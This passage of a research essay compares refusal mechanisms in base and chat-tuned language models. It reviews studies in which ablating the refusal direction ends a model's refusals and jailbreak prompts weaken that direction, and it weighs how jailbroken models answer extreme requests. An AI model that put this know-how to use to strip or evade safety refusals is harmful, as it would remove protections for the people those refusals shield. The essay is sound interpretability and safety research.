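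In the September 2024 test, the refusal direction from the chat-tuned model could both induce and stop refusals in the base model for two of the three pairs, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers concluded that tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism in those two pairs. In the third pair, LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna, the direction could only induce refusals in the base model, and the researchers thought tuning might have changed the mechanism more drastically.

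Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse transfer, from base to tuned models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests, and the official chat version refused 98%. Removing the chat version's own refusal direction cut its refusals to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from it only cut them to 95%. Du and colleagues also concluded that the refusal direction transferred poorly in the Qwen and Gemma pairs from the 2024 test. A direction that separates true statements from false ones did transfer well, so tuning doesn't substantially change every direction.

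These findings are compatible, because tuning could keep the base model's mechanism and add to it. The tuned direction would then work on both models, and the base direction only on the base model. The failed transfer is also weaker evidence than it seems. Removing the base direction from the base model itself only lowered refusals from 21% to 17%, so it was probably a poor estimate of whatever made that model refuse. When Du and colleagues added it to a version of Llama that had received only the first stage of chat tuning, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 85%, so some connection between the base direction and refusal had survived that stage.

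Two studies of OLMo models support the view that tuning builds something new. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared released checkpoints and found that the base model rarely refused and had a negligible refusal signal. After the first stage of tuning, the model refused nearly all of the selected prompts, and the refusal direction changed little in later stages. The checkpoints differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

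*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) separates understanding morality from deciding to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson used short stories, fables and everyday moral judgements to find directions in OLMo-3-7B that distinguish moral from neutral text. He then compared these directions across training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. After 1,000 training steps, the moral directions already had a similarity of 0.869 to their form at the end of pretraining. The first stage of tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change them.

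Refusal developed differently. The base model's nearest equivalent to a refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the tuned model's refusal direction, about twice what a matched chance comparison would give. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes it as a weak precursor. It did not get closer to the tuned direction late in pretraining.

The moral directions appeared early in training, long before OLMo-3's developers added instruction data, which suggests that they came from ordinary web text. This is the clearest sign so far that a base model learns to recognise moral content from human writing, though a model can recognise such content without being averse to harm.

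To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgements and swapped parts of the model's internal activity between them. Swapping 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harmfulness rather than on the model's broader moral understanding. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 ended its refusals and left the accuracy of its moral judgements almost unchanged, at 73% compared with 75%.

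This causal result comes from one model. With only 42 pairs, the 95% interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one of the tests, so it is poorly suited to studying refusal. A similar swap in Llama-3.1-8B gave 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, and removing its refusals lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%. So refusal in Llama does seem to draw on broader moral content.

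Nguyen and colleagues found that all three of their tuning methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and that tuning with safety reasoning produced a direction unlike the other two. Different tuning methods may therefore add different things to a model.

Agreement among the models would not make me more confident in my reading of the evidence, because a low cosine similarity doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. A more direct test would be to apply OLMo-3's tuned direction to its base version, as the 2024 team did with Qwen and Gemma. For those two models, an attack that suppresses the refusal direction could make the tuned model less reluctant than its base version. Xie and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts weaken activity along this direction in chat-tuned models, so the concern also applies to attackers who can't edit a model's internals.

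### What a jailbroken model still owes to its tuning

A jailbroken chat model differs from a base model in that it still follows instructions. Given an elaborately disguised version of the diary question, a base model might continue with a joke from a forum. A jailbroken chat model is more likely to produce a complete, well-organised answer, because its tuning rewarded such answers. Its tendency to help may therefore come partly from tuning, even if its knowledge comes from pretraining.

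If learning to follow instructions removed a substantial reluctance, models tuned without safety examples should refuse much less than their base versions. Llama-3.1-8B shows little sign of this. The base version refused 21% of Du and colleagues' requests, and a version that An, Kim and Kim tuned on ordinary instructions, with no added refusals, refused 22% of a different set. The scoring also differed, so the close match is partly luck.

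Some jailbreaks may work by changing the implied speaker or genre, as the simulator view would predict. Such a jailbreak gives little evidence about the assistant character, but it is evidence that the model's aversion to harm does not hold across contexts.

Nguyen and colleagues' StrongREJECT prompts include plain requests, role play and requests for encyclopedia-style text, so scoring each type separately would help to test this. If role play raised the harmful-response rate of a base model as much as that of its tuned version, the change of character would explain the increase. An increase only in the tuned version would more likely mean that the attack was getting around something that tuning had added.

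Base models also refuse in some contexts, so a model may keep some reluctance even after its chat tuning is undone. Olmo-3-7B, for example, refused more than half of the unsafe XSTest requests before its chat tuning. A jailbreak that made the tuned version comply with nearly all of them would have overcome the base model's refusals too, whatever their source. Jailbreaks can show that a model's reluctance was too weak to withstand a particular attack, but measuring how much reluctance it had before chat tuning requires testing the base model.

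A commenter on the 2024 results, who had tested models for dangerous capabilities, described a subtler kind of reluctance. After getting past a refusal with a jailbreak or examples in the prompt, the commenter usually received a weaker answer than a fine-tuned model would give. This happened mainly with extreme requests, such as plans for mass killing, and much less with ordinary crimes such as car theft. The commenter gave no figures and had not published the tests.

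Most jailbreak studies would miss this effect. Wei and colleagues, for example, counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. If the effect is real, the better answers from fine-tuned models suggest that missing knowledge is not the cause, but the effect could still come from chat tuning rather than pretraining. To help tell which, researchers could grade the answers of a base model and its jailbroken chat version to extreme, ordinary and equally difficult harmless requests.
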